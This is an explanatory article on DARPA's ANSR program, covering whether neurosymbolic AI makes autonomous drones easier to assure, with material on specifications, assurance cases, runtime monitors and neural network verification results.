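# DARPA's ANSR program and whether neurosymbolic AI makes autonomous systems easier to assure

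## What is ANSR, and what does it mean to assure a learned system?

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research. DARPA opened it in June 2022. The teams it funds combine neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, which works through explicit rules and models. They also look for evidence that would justify relying on the combined system in an autonomous machine. The program's test case is a drone that searches part of a city without human help.

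*Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA's call for bids, described how the military did this job at the time. Soldiers either went forward themselves or steered a drone by remote control. Someone had to watch the drone's video feed, tell adversaries from non-combatants, work out what people were doing, choose where to look next, and keep the aircraft safe and unseen. In the mission DARPA wants, the operator only marks an area of interest (AOI), a region where targets may be. The drone then surveys the area and builds a common operating picture (COP), a shared, updated map of who and what is there.

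An operator who steers the drone can see and correct a mistake as it happens, but one who has only drawn a box on a map finds out later, if at all. The drone also carries an "effects" payload, the military term for a weapon or other means of acting on a target. A human supervisor still controls the payload's release, but DARPA regards any aircraft that carries one as safety-critical and wants strong guarantees of collision avoidance and mission performance.

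DARPA informally describes trust as confidence in an autonomous system's ability to perform an "underspecified" task. Nobody can write down in advance everything that a good search of a city district involves, for example, so the operator's trust has to cover more than any list of requirements. Assurance is narrower, because it is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its stated requirements.

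### Networks, rules and hybrids

Suppose the drone must find a red SUV, its entity of interest (EOI), and stay out of the airspace over a hospital, a keep-out zone (KOZ).

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes pixels from the drone's camera as numbers, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear operations, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for "red SUV". Training sets the weights. Engineers run the network on many labelled pictures, measure how far its scores are from the labels, shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. DARPA pictures this as climbing a hill, where each point is one setting of the weights and the height is how well the network fits the data. The summit is the best fit, but it doesn't show what produced the data. If every SUV in the training pictures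 stood on asphalt, the network's SUV score may depend partly on the asphalt.

In an end-to-end network, one such function turns camera images and position readings into steering commands, with no hand-specified steps between. The drone may well avoid flying over the hospital if training rewarded that, but the network contains no explicit rule against it. An engineer who wants to check that the drone will avoid the hospital can only watch its behaviour or analyse the network's weights.

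Symbolic reasoning is the older approach, and DARPA's examples of it include condition-based rules, finite state machines and differential equations. A rule for the drone might reject any route that crosses the hospital zone. A state machine, which is a set of modes with fixed conditions for switching between them, might move the drone from "search" to "inspect" when a candidate vehicle appears and to "return" when the battery runs low. A differential equation predicts where the aircraft will be in two seconds, given its speed and the wind. Engineers can read, edit and analyse each of these with existing tools, but they have never managed to write a rule that works well for identifying a "red SUV" from pixels.

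AI researchers have no agreed definition of "symbolic." For that reason, in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a document for bidders on a newer program, DARPA would not confirm that automated reasoning always operates on symbolic variables. For ANSR, the examples serve as the definition, and all of them are things an engineer can state explicitly and inspect.

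A neurosymbolic, or hybrid, system combines a neural network with explicit rules, programs or logic to produce its output. In the simplest version, a network turns sensor data into statements such as "red SUV, north side of the square, score 0.9", a step called perception, and a rule-based planner uses those statements to choose a route. DARPA asked for tighter integration, in which the two parts correct each other during training and in operation. For example, if the network placed an SUV on a fourth-floor roof, the system could use background knowledge about where people park to catch the likely error and re-examine the image. DARPA hopes engineers will be able to check the explicit part.

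### Proved, tested or argued

Checking requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The hospital rule is easy to specify. If p(t) is the drone's position at time t, K is the keep-out zone and T is the length of the mission, the rule is that p(t) lies outside K for every t from 0 to T. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the same rule is written G ¬inK, which means "at every moment, not in K". "Find the red SUV" is much harder to specify. No formula defines which arrangements of pixels count as a red SUV, so engineers have to rely on labelled examples or on error rates, such as missing no more than one SUV in twenty by daylight.

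Even with a good specification, an engineer who calls the drone "assured" could mean quite different things.

A proof covers every case within its assumptions, even when there are infinitely many possible routes. The engineer writes a mathematical model of the planner and the aircraft's motion, then shows that no route the planner can output enters K. The proof is only as good as the model. If satellite positioning drifts by thirty metres and the model doesn't account for it, the drone can cross the hospital grounds even though the theorem is true.

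A test covers only the cases someone ran. Suppose the drone flies 1,000 missions and never enters the zone. If the true incursion rate were p per mission, the probability of this record would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.003. The engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3 in 1,000. This evidence is valuable because it comes from the real aircraft, including its positioning errors. But the figure applies only to missions drawn from the same mix as the tested ones, so it offers little assurance against an opponent who deliberately picks the conditions.

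The remaining possibility is to argue from mixed evidence, and the usual form is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The claim here might be that the drone will stay out of the hospital zone on missions in this district. Beneath it stand three pieces of evidence:

- a proof that the planner never outputs a route within 30 metres of the zone;
- flight tests in which the positioning error between these buildings stayed under 20 metres;
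- simulations in which gusts pushed the drone less than 5 metres off its route.

Twenty plus five is less than thirty, so the claim follows, provided that the tests and simulations covered the worst conditions in the district. A reviewer can challenge that assumption, perhaps by asking whether anyone measured the positioning error under jamming. An assurance case inherits the weaknesses of everything in it, but it is the only one of these methods that connects the planner's code to an actual aircraft flying over a street.

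Engineers can strengthen such a case with a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in operation and triggers a fallback when a condition is violated. The drone's monitor could check several times a second whether the current course leads into the zone and, if so, hand control to a simple routine that hovers or turns away. The engineers then need to prove properties of the small monitor and fallback, and much less about the large network. An earlier DARPA program, Assured Autonomy, produced monitors of this kind, along with verification tools and a framework for assurance cases. DARPA acknowledged that a fallback that triggers too often keeps a system safe but prevents it from completing its mission.

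ANSR's assurance teams are to establish formally that a system meets its specification. Because DARPA thought it unlikely that anyone could analyse all of the system's behaviour in advance, the teams are also to estimate the risk in whatever remains unproven. The assured region is DARPA's term for the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that the system meets its specification. Everything else is a region of "no-assurance". The assured region should cover as many of the mission's likely conditions as possible.

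One problem DARPA lists for the teams to study is that weakening a specification can enlarge the assured region. Suppose engineers can show that the drone stays at least 30 metres from the hospital in winds of up to 8 metres per second. If they relax the requirement to 15 metres, the same analysis might hold in winds of up to 12 metres per second. A large assured region therefore means little unless one knows what the specification required.

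DARPA uses the word "assurance" in more than one sense. Grosof (2026), who manages the newer CLARA program, presented it to bidders in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* and equated assurance with verifiability plus strong explainability, both delivered through automated proofs in logic. That is close to "proved" alone, except that people must also be able to follow the proof. Learned components still introduce uncertainty. One prospective bidder objected that most machine learning systems output real numbers, and that reasoning over them yields guarantees only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. DARPA replied that it wants CLARA's conclusions to carry probabilities together with information about those probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. In the drone's case,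 the proof would end with "the SUV is in the square with probability between 0.85 and 0.95". If the network's scores were inaccurate, that interval could be wrong even though every step of the proof was valid.

### DARPA's definition of a trustworthy system

For ANSR, DARPA defines a system as trustworthy if it is robust to perturbations, supported by an assurance framework, and predictable with respect to a specification.

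A perturbation is a change to the input or the scene. Some are "domain-informed" changes that someone who knows the setting would expect, such as dusk, smoke or a street full of delivery vans. Others are adversarial, as when somebody paints a pattern on the SUV's roof to fool the network. A robust drone keeps working through both. The assurance framework has to create and analyse "heterogenous evidence" about safety and risk, the mixed kind of argument in the hospital example. Predictability is relative to a specification and to models of "fitness", presumably how well the system does its job. An operator who knows the hospital rule should be able to predict that the drone will go around the grounds, even in a district where it has never flown.

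DARPA requires the drone to be robust and predictable, and it also requires an assurance framework, which concerns the engineers' evidence about the drone. By this definition, a drone could fly faultlessly for ten years without being trustworthy if nobody had assembled the grounds for expecting it to. This is a reasonable demand because a buyer has to decide before that flight record exists.

DARPA conceded that trustworthiness is hard to quantify and made measuring it a research task. It proposed two dimensions. The first is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when events depart from the planned scenario, and the second is the transparency and predictability that come from assurance arguments and evidence. Evaluators can measure lost performance fairly easily, but it is much less clear how to quantify transparency.

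The definition includes nothing about neural networks or symbols, so an end-to-end network could in principle satisfy it and a hybrid could fail it. The program's hypothesis, which DARPA labelled as such, is that hybrids will satisfy it more easily.

### Who runs the program

DARPA (2022) announced ANSR on 3 June 2022, two days after the solicitation's date, with Sandeep Neema as program manager. Alvaro Velasquez, whose research combines formal language theory with machine learning, took over within months. He discusses how he inherited the program in DARPA's *The model (and simulation) researcher* (2022), a podcast episode from that November.

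The solicitation divided the work into four technical areas (TAs). DARPA's announcement of 25 September 2023, *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions*, lists the teams and their roles.

| Technical area | Task | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Algorithms and Architectures | Build hybrid AI for perception, planning and control | Carnegie Mellon University; Collins Aerospace; Monash University; SRI International; University of California, Berkeley; University of California, Los Angeles; University of Central Florida; Vanderbilt University |
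| TA2, Specification and Assurance | Prove that the hybrids meet their specifications, and estimate the risk where proof runs out | SRI International; Vanderbilt University; University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace |
| TA3, Platforms and Capability Demonstration | Provide the drone platform, the simulations and the challenge problems | Systems & Technology Research (STR) |
| TA4, Assurance Assays and Evaluation | Attack the assurance claims and measure performance | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory |

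All four assurance teams also build algorithms. Assurance and algorithms were the only two areas that DARPA let bidders combine. Combining them gives a team a strong reason to design a system that it can later analyse. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* shows how much there can be to analyse. Its framework, TrinityNS, combines foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) with logic programming and generative AI that handles several kinds of data. The drawback is that the people who argue that a system is safe also built it. Part of the Applied Physics Laboratory's job is to offset this. It builds none of the algorithms and acts as a red team, a group that attacks claims to test whether they hold.

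DARPA planned three phases, from simulated environments to a live exercise at a military site. The Information Innovation Office, which issued the solicitation and runs the program, changed its name to the Information Processing Techniques Office in May 2026, with Patrick Lincoln as director (DARPA, 2026).

Velasquez is probably still ANSR's manager, though the evidence for 2026 is thin. His undated University of Colorado Boulder faculty profile, *Alvaro Velasquez*, describes him as a DARPA program manager who leads programs on neuro-symbolic AI and autonomy, but it does not mention ANSR by name. The program's budget fell sharply for fiscal 2026. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) attributes the drop to an internal realignment and, probably, to work nearing completion.

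## Why did DARPA expect symbolic reasoning to make autonomy easier to assure?

By 2022 machine learning had improved a great deal, and so had the tools for checking systems that contain it, yet highly autonomous machines were still out of the military's reach. DARPA blamed fundamental limits of learning from data alone. Its case for hybrids has six premises and a conclusion:

1. A learned system often fails in conditions unlike its training data, and engineers cannot read the reasons for its outputs from its weights.
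2. Engineers who find a defect in such a system can only retrain it, which may neither remove the defect nor make the system generalise better.
3. A runtime monitor with a fallback keeps the system safe, but a brittle network triggers the fallback so often that the machine cannot finish its mission.
4. Engineers can analyse hand-written rules and models with existing tools, and can build large systems from reusable modules.
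5. Hand-written systems cope badly with raw sensor data and with situations that their authors did not foresee.
6. Several weaknesses of learned systems come from their lack of background knowledge and from the habit of treating each data set as unrelated to the others.
7. Therefore a hybrid that learns from data and also reasons with explicit knowledge should be robust, generalise to new situations and supply evidence for assurance.

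The premise about fallbacks explains why DARPA wanted more than its earlier Assured Autonomy program had delivered. For example, if a monitor sends the drone home at random moments, on average once every ten minutes of flight, the chance of completing a 40-minute search is e^(−4), or less than 2%.

DARPA cited Cyc, a knowledge base that Douglas Lenat's team built to give computers common sense, as an example of the limits of hand-written knowledge. Cyc contains millions of concepts and tens of millions of rules but is still inadequate for many real-world tasks. A drone over a city would need the same kind of knowledge, for example that a crowd outside a stadium on match day is normal. Cyc's limits are also a problem for ANSR, because if nobody can write all of this knowledge down, a hybrid system has to learn some of its rules from data, and those rules can be wrong in the same ways as the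 data.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because a hybrid might combine the weaknesses of its parts instead of their strengths. DARPA cited theoretical work for the claim that learned systems are fundamentally vulnerable to adversarial inputs. If so, the network that handles a hybrid's perception is vulnerable too. Two early results still encouraged DARPA. REVEL learns control programs small enough to verify, and 3DP3 uses symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects are.

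### The training loop

In the hybrid version of DARPA's hill climb, training alternates between adjusting the weights and searching for rules. DARPA called this scheme notional and let bidders propose others, but it shows where DARPA expected the benefits to come from.

Take a system that learns from drone video to predict where the cars at a junction will be in three seconds. The engineers supply a stock of domain primitives, the building blocks of possible explanations, such as "follow the lane", "brake at a steady rate" and "the light is red". Training then goes as follows:

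1. The training software adjusts the network's weights a little, in the direction that improves the fit to the recorded movements.
2. A search procedure looks for a composition of primitives, in effect a short program, that reproduces the same movements. It might find "follow the lane, and brake if the light is red".
3. The software combines the program's predictions with the network's and measures the fit again.
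4. The cycle repeats. A later search might add "brake if someone is on the crossing". When another round leaves the program unchanged, training ends.

If J(w, s) stands for how well weights w and program s together fit the data, one way to write round k is

w₍ₖ₊₁₎ = w₍ₖ₎ + η ∇J(w₍ₖ₎, s₍ₖ₎), with the gradient taken over w

s₍ₖ₊₁₎ = the program s with the highest J(w₍ₖ₊₁₎, s)

where η is a small step size. The loop stops at a fixpoint, where s₍ₖ₊₁₎ = s₍ₖ₎. DARPA wanted the finished system to work in a similar way in operation, revising its answer until it agrees with both the network and the program.

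The rule that cars brake at red lights holds even in districts where the road surface and buildings look nothing like the training video, so predictions based on it should work there too. Engineers can also check the program against a specification.

However, the search takes a lot of computation. Even with only 20 primitives and programs of six steps, there are 20^6, or 64 million, candidates. The fixpoint guarantees only that a new search with the current weights would find no better program. A better pair of weights and program may exist elsewhere. A stable program may also fail to describe the real cause. If people were on the crossing at every red light in the video, "brake for people" and "brake at red lights" would fit equally well.

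### Does readable imply verifiable?

People who call symbolic systems checkable often conflate verification with validation. In verification, software tests whether a system satisfies a specification, which doesn't require human-readable rules. In validation, a person judges whether the specification describes the right behavior, and so needs rules they can read.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 adults could validate rules for one team's robots in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities over time. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a losing plan, or could not be satisfied by any plan. The average score was 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. Participants were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than right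 when the rules allowed a loss. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored better, but they also tended to be overconfident.

Most of the participants were not specialists, and engineers on a weapons program would have more time and training. Still, the participants' errors were more often the dangerous kind, approving bad rules. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed people can interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

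How hard a policy is to verify depends heavily on its size. A policy is a function that picks an agent's next action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate larger networks. These included linear formulas, decision trees and tiny neural networks. They translated the policies into plain step-by-step code and measured how long each took to choose an action and how much space its code filled. Trees ran quickly because each decision follows a single branch, but the code for a complete tree could be longer than for a comparable network. A small network gave the best trade-off between simplicity and performance in a moon-landing task, and a tree did in the video game Pong. No small policy solved Seaquest, a game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe, compared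 with 20 for Pong.

Verification time rose steeply with network size. Kohler and colleagues did not time the trees, because trees require different verification software, which would have made the comparison unfair. They criticised earlier work for making that comparison. So there is good evidence that small policies are easier to verify, but less evidence that symbolic policies are easier to verify than networks of the same size. A busy city district, with dozens of vehicles and people to track, is probably closer to Seaquest than to Pong.

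### Does a verified part make a verified whole?

Suppose engineers prove that the drone's planner never chooses a route within 20 metres of any person on its map, and that the aircraft flies its routes exactly. Then

P(drone comes too close) ≤ P(planner breaks the rule, given a correct map) + P(map is wrong) = 0 + P(map is wrong).

If perception leaves a person off the map on one mission in fifty, the proof can't guarantee a failure rate below 2%. Engineers still benefit because they can now concentrate on the map, but perception, which produces the map, was already the hard part.

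Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that it is still an open research question when guarantees about components extend to a complete system. Even a "shield", a layer that blocks any action its rules forbid, gives guarantees only under assumptions about perception and the environment. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about industrial AI, that companies build modules separately and chain them together, so errors spread from one to the next and nobody can guarantee the overall behaviour. They propose a remedy similar to DARPA's, embedding the symbolic reasoning in the learned components.

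DARPA expected the network and the rules to perform better if they kept correcting each other, but this tighter integration also makes the system harder to prove things about. Engineers can study a planner by itself if it only receives a map. With mutual correction, engineers have to analyse the network and the rules together, and DARPA listed the effects of such feedback loops among the problems for its assurance teams. In the junction example, the program might output "brake" while the network adds a correction. Unless the engineers cap the size of that correction, a proof about the program establishes almost nothing about the final prediction.

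### Does background knowledge help when it is wrong?

Marra and colleagues warn that background knowledge, which DARPA counts as a benefit, can make a system perform worse if its constraints are incorrect or too strict. The damage depends on the kind of error. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports a test in which a network saw pairs of handwritten digits and learned only from their sums, with background rules as extra guidance. With good rules, the full system identified the individual digits almost perfectly in nine runs out of ten, while four competing methods never did. Performance declined gradually when rules were deleted at random. Adding one deliberately misleading rule pulled the system towards a wrong reading of the digits, and the effect grew as the rule was given more weight.

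This kind of damage may not show up in the final answers. When the researchers removed the most informative rule, the network's score for recognising single digits fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1, but its accuracy on the sums stayed near 99%.

Flawed rules can also distort what the network learns. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, studied a hybrid that identified plants by applying a forestry database's rules to a network's description of a leaf. In cases where the hybrid named the right plant and a general model using the same rules did not, human judges rejected the hybrid's description of the leaf's edge 59% of the time and of its shape 60% of the time. The rules depended on details that the photographs didn't clearly show, and the network had learned to supply whatever description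 led to the right name.

*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out that adding even correct knowledge can change the training objective in unpredictable ways and make the right model harder to reach.

Hybrid systems tolerate some error. In simulated robot tasks such as putting blocks in bowls, *Learning for Long-Horizon Planning via Neuro-Symbolic Abductive Imitation* (2024) found that a hybrid planner still beat purely data-driven methods when only 75% of its symbols were correct. But those errors were in reading the scene, and the rules were sound. Suppose instead that a drone had a faulty rule that dismissed any SUV on a roof as a false detection. It would do well in most districts but fail at every rooftop car park, and an opponent who knew the rule could avoid detection by parking there.

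### The forecast about scaling

In 2022 DARPA also explained why it would not wait for bigger networks. Companies were building models with hundreds of billions of parameters, a trend DARPA judged unsustainable because of the computing power and data it consumed. DARPA added that the trend did not suit defence, where data and computing power are scarce and systems must be auditable and work in unfamiliar places.

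This was wrong as a prediction that growth would soon stall. Google's Gemini Ultra passed a trillion parameters, at an estimated training cost of $191 million, and companies kept scaling up. General models now write software, answer questions about images and, together with proof-checking programs, produce mathematical proofs. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes systems without explicit symbols as the state of the art in domains that researchers had long regarded as symbolic.

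In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence that large networks combine familiar ideas in new ways and learn from few examples, abilities that many cognitive scientists had thought required symbols. This evidence weakens the premise that networks can't go beyond their training data. They also noted that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation could still lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request.

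Assurance depends as much on how these models represent rules as on their scores. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports that networks develop symbolic structure without being given any, but that this structure was only approximate in the language model's encodings. An engineer who wants to prove that a drone always avoids a hospital needs the rule to hold exactly.

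The strongest general systems also rely heavily on symbolic tools. Chiatti and colleagues count Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as neurosymbolic because a network proposes the steps of a proof and the proof language Lean checks them. That fits DARPA's expectation that guarantees would come from an explicit component. But Lean can check a proof against an exact statement of the theorem, and nobody has an exact definition of "red SUV" to check the drone against.

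### Velasquez and his critics

Alvaro Velasquez, who took over ANSR in 2022, has continued to argue against relying on scale. He had left DARPA by June 2025, when the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) described him as a program manager "until recently".

In May 2025 he published a fuller version of the argument with Sandeep Neema, ANSR's first manager, and others. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) reuses the picture of the hill and adds a proposed mechanism. Some parts of the hill are "sharp", meaning that a small change in the weights changes the fit abruptly, and training tends to get stuck there. Companies smooth the terrain by adding data and parameters. A hybrid would instead translate, or "lift", the problem into symbols at a sharp region, use symbolic reasoning to get across, and "project" the result back into weights. Small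 networks would then be enough for the smooth parts. The paper illustrates this mechanism with a drawing but doesn't test it.

Their best evidence for the drone is a model of an off-road vehicle that combined networks with the equations of physics. It predicted the vehicle's motion as well as the best existing method, with 1% of the training data and about 97% fewer parameters. Their example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, is weaker. AlphaStar played much worse without its training on 987,000 human games, but recorded games are data for a network to imitate, so the example supports using human knowledge in general more than symbolic reasoning.

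Velasquez and colleagues also doubted that models could learn logical reasoning from data, but they based this on tests from 2023 and 2024, and newer systems have surpassed those results. Despite the paper's title, they concede that scale is not a problem in itself and that the two approaches complement each other.

The best-known case for scale is the 2019 "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a domain. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) finds the evidence thin on both sides, since Sutton's argument is historical and the demonstrations of hybrids come from researchers already committed to them. It cites one direct measurement, by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, of networks that predict the forces between atoms.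 Networks with the symmetries of physics built in kept their advantage as they grew, so scale did not make correct structure redundant in that case.

Stein and colleagues accept part of both positions. They keep the symbolic program but replace the specially trained network with a large general model that they prompt without further training. The trained hybrids led by 11 to 31 percentage points on three of five standard tests, and the general models led by 15 and 39 points on the other two. The gap narrowed as the general models grew. Slight image noise also hurt the trained hybrids more. By this account, the symbolic program is worth keeping, but larger general models weaken the case for ANSR's plan to train networks and rules together.

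### Small computers and scarce data

DARPA's narrower point about defence has held up better than its forecast. Training costs matter less than they did in 2022, because the military can start from a model that a company has already paid to train. But a drone that must work alone still has to run its software on board, within tight limits on weight and power, because an opponent can jam the link to a data centre.

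Hybrids can help here. *REASON* (2026) reports that small neurosymbolic systems matched or beat much larger commercial language models on reasoning tasks. But the symbolic part also needs processor time, so a small network doesn't guarantee that the whole system needs little computation. Marra and colleagues note that exact reasoning with probabilities can become intractable as the number of symbols grows, and that approximations weaken the guarantees. The off-road vehicle used physics equations that take little computation to evaluate, but a drone that has to weigh thousands of possible explanations for a street scene might not have that advantage.

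Scarce data is still a problem too, though a smaller one for everyday objects, which appear often in the training data of general models. Deng and Li argue in *How large language models need symbolism* (2025) that scaling works only where data is abundant. Simulation can't always supply the missing data, because some simulators are too slow. Velasquez, in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2022), compared OpenAI's program for the game Dota, which trained on 45,000 years of play, with military simulators that need minutes or hours for each run. At one minute per run, ten million runs on a single machine would take 19 years.

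## What can be assured about an end-to-end network?

Rules and logic make assurance easier only if they improve on what engineers can establish about a network without them. Engineers can prove some properties of networks with millions of weights, track a small network's behavior through several seconds of flight, add a monitor to a large network, or count its failures over millions of miles.

### Proving a property of a network

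A verification tool takes a range of inputs and a specification, and tries either to prove that every input in the range meets the specification or to find one that doesn't. The leading tools use bound propagation, which calculates limits on the neurons' values layer by layer.

Suppose a tiny network keeps the drone on its route. The input x is the drone's sideways distance from the route, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The output y is a steering command, which must never exceed 0.6. Between them sit two ReLU neurons, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

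h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

A tool can cover every x in three steps:

1. It bounds each neuron separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This limit is too loose to prove anything. It combines the largest h₁, which needs x = 1, with the smallest h₂, which needs x to be 0.5 or less.
2. It replaces each neuron's bent graph with a straight line in x, which keeps track of the shared input. Over the whole range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never below (x − 0.5)/4. Therefore y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which is better but still above 0.6.
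3. It splits the range at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on. For negative x both neurons output zero, so y = 0. For positive x, h₁ is exactly x and h₂ is never below (x − 0.5)/2, so y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both halves stay under 0.6, which completes the proof.

This splitting, called branch and bound, takes most of the computing time. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of "on" and "off", more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Tools avoid checking most of these because many neurons never switch within the range, and a good bound can settle a large group of cases at once.

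An annual competition measures how far neural network verification scales. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

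| Network | Weights | Inputs that the property covers | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One photo, with each pixel changed by up to 1/255 of full brightness | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | One photo with small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 200 |
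| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | One photo, with pixel changes of five sizes | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGG-16, a classifier of everyday photos | 138 million | One photo, with changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The overall rate of 94% partly reflects which problems people submitted. Almost a third of them concern two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Without those problems, its rate is 91%. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every VGG-16 problem but left 77 of the transformer problems open, although VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers. The transformers contain more complicated operations, and their problem set excludes those that a simple method could already prove.

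The field is growing quickly. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, counted seven teams and ten scored problem sets. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 sets, and the 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets. But the largest network is still VGG-16, which was already in the 2023 competition. The tools have also become easier to build. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner, and its two developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

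ANSR has helped raise this baseline. Ladner and colleagues list an ANSR contract among their research funding. Vanderbilt University, one of the program's assurance teams, entered two tools.

The proofs themselves can be wrong because the tools have bugs. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers of those problems warn that they may not expose faulty verifiers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many tools prove results for exact arithmetic, but a drone's computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the aircraft.

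Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, labels 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57% of the images correctly, and the proof holds for 35%. Ordinary networks, which have no such proof, label well over 95% of the same images correctly.

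### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

Pedestrians pose the same problem as the red SUV, since no formula defines which images contain one. Researchers therefore prove a substitute. They take a photo x₀ that a person has labelled and show that

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then the network gives x the same label as x₀.

The meaning of "pedestrian" comes from the person who labelled the photo, and the formula only requires that nearly identical photos get the same label. Proving this for ten thousand photos covers only those photos and images nearly identical to them. A photo of the same street taken the next day, with the sun lower and people in different places, will not be within 2/255 of any of the ten thousand.

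Some researchers have replaced arbitrary pixel changes with changes that occur in the world. In the MetaRoom problems, the camera moves or turns slightly in an indoor scene, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100. But the example of a movement that Ladner and colleagues give is a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers in less than a microsecond.

One way to avoid the problem is to use inputs other than images. ACAS Xu takes five numbers that describe the encounter between two aircraft, so an engineer can write "if the intruder is far away and much slower" as a set of ranges. A proof about those ranges assumes that another component has measured the intruder's position and speed correctly.

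Another approach is to have a second network generate the images. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers trained a generator to produce the camera's view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. They then joined the generator to the steering network and verified the pair as one function of four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 problems. The result covers every view the generator can produce, but nobody has proved that those include every view a camera would capture on a real taxiway. The generator may be unable to produce a puddle or a parked fuel truck, for example. City streets vary far more than taxiways, so a generator for the drone's mission would be much harder to build and to trust.

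The shortage of proofs for traffic signs may have a simpler cause. The tools found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, so most of those networks do fail under small changes. Formal verification exposed this defect, and a better specification would not fix it.

### A network in a control loop

A correct steering command at one moment doesn't guarantee a safe flight, because each command changes the state from which the network calculates the next one. Reachability analysis follows the loop:

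1. Start with a set S₀ that contains every state the drone might be in, such as all positions within 40 centimetres of the launch point.
2. Use bound propagation to find a set U₀ that contains every command the network could give from S₀.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a set S₁ that contains every state the drone could reach in one control period, from any state in S₀ under any command in U₀.
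4. Repeat with S₁, and check that none of the sets touches a forbidden region.

The third step often pairs a state with a command that the network would never give in that state, so the sets grow faster than the real uncertainty. If each time step enlarged the set by 10%, a 40-centimetre uncertainty would grow to 47 metres after 50 time steps, and the analysis could no longer rule out a collision with anything nearby. Tools limit this growth by tracking how commands depend on states or by splitting the initial set into small pieces.

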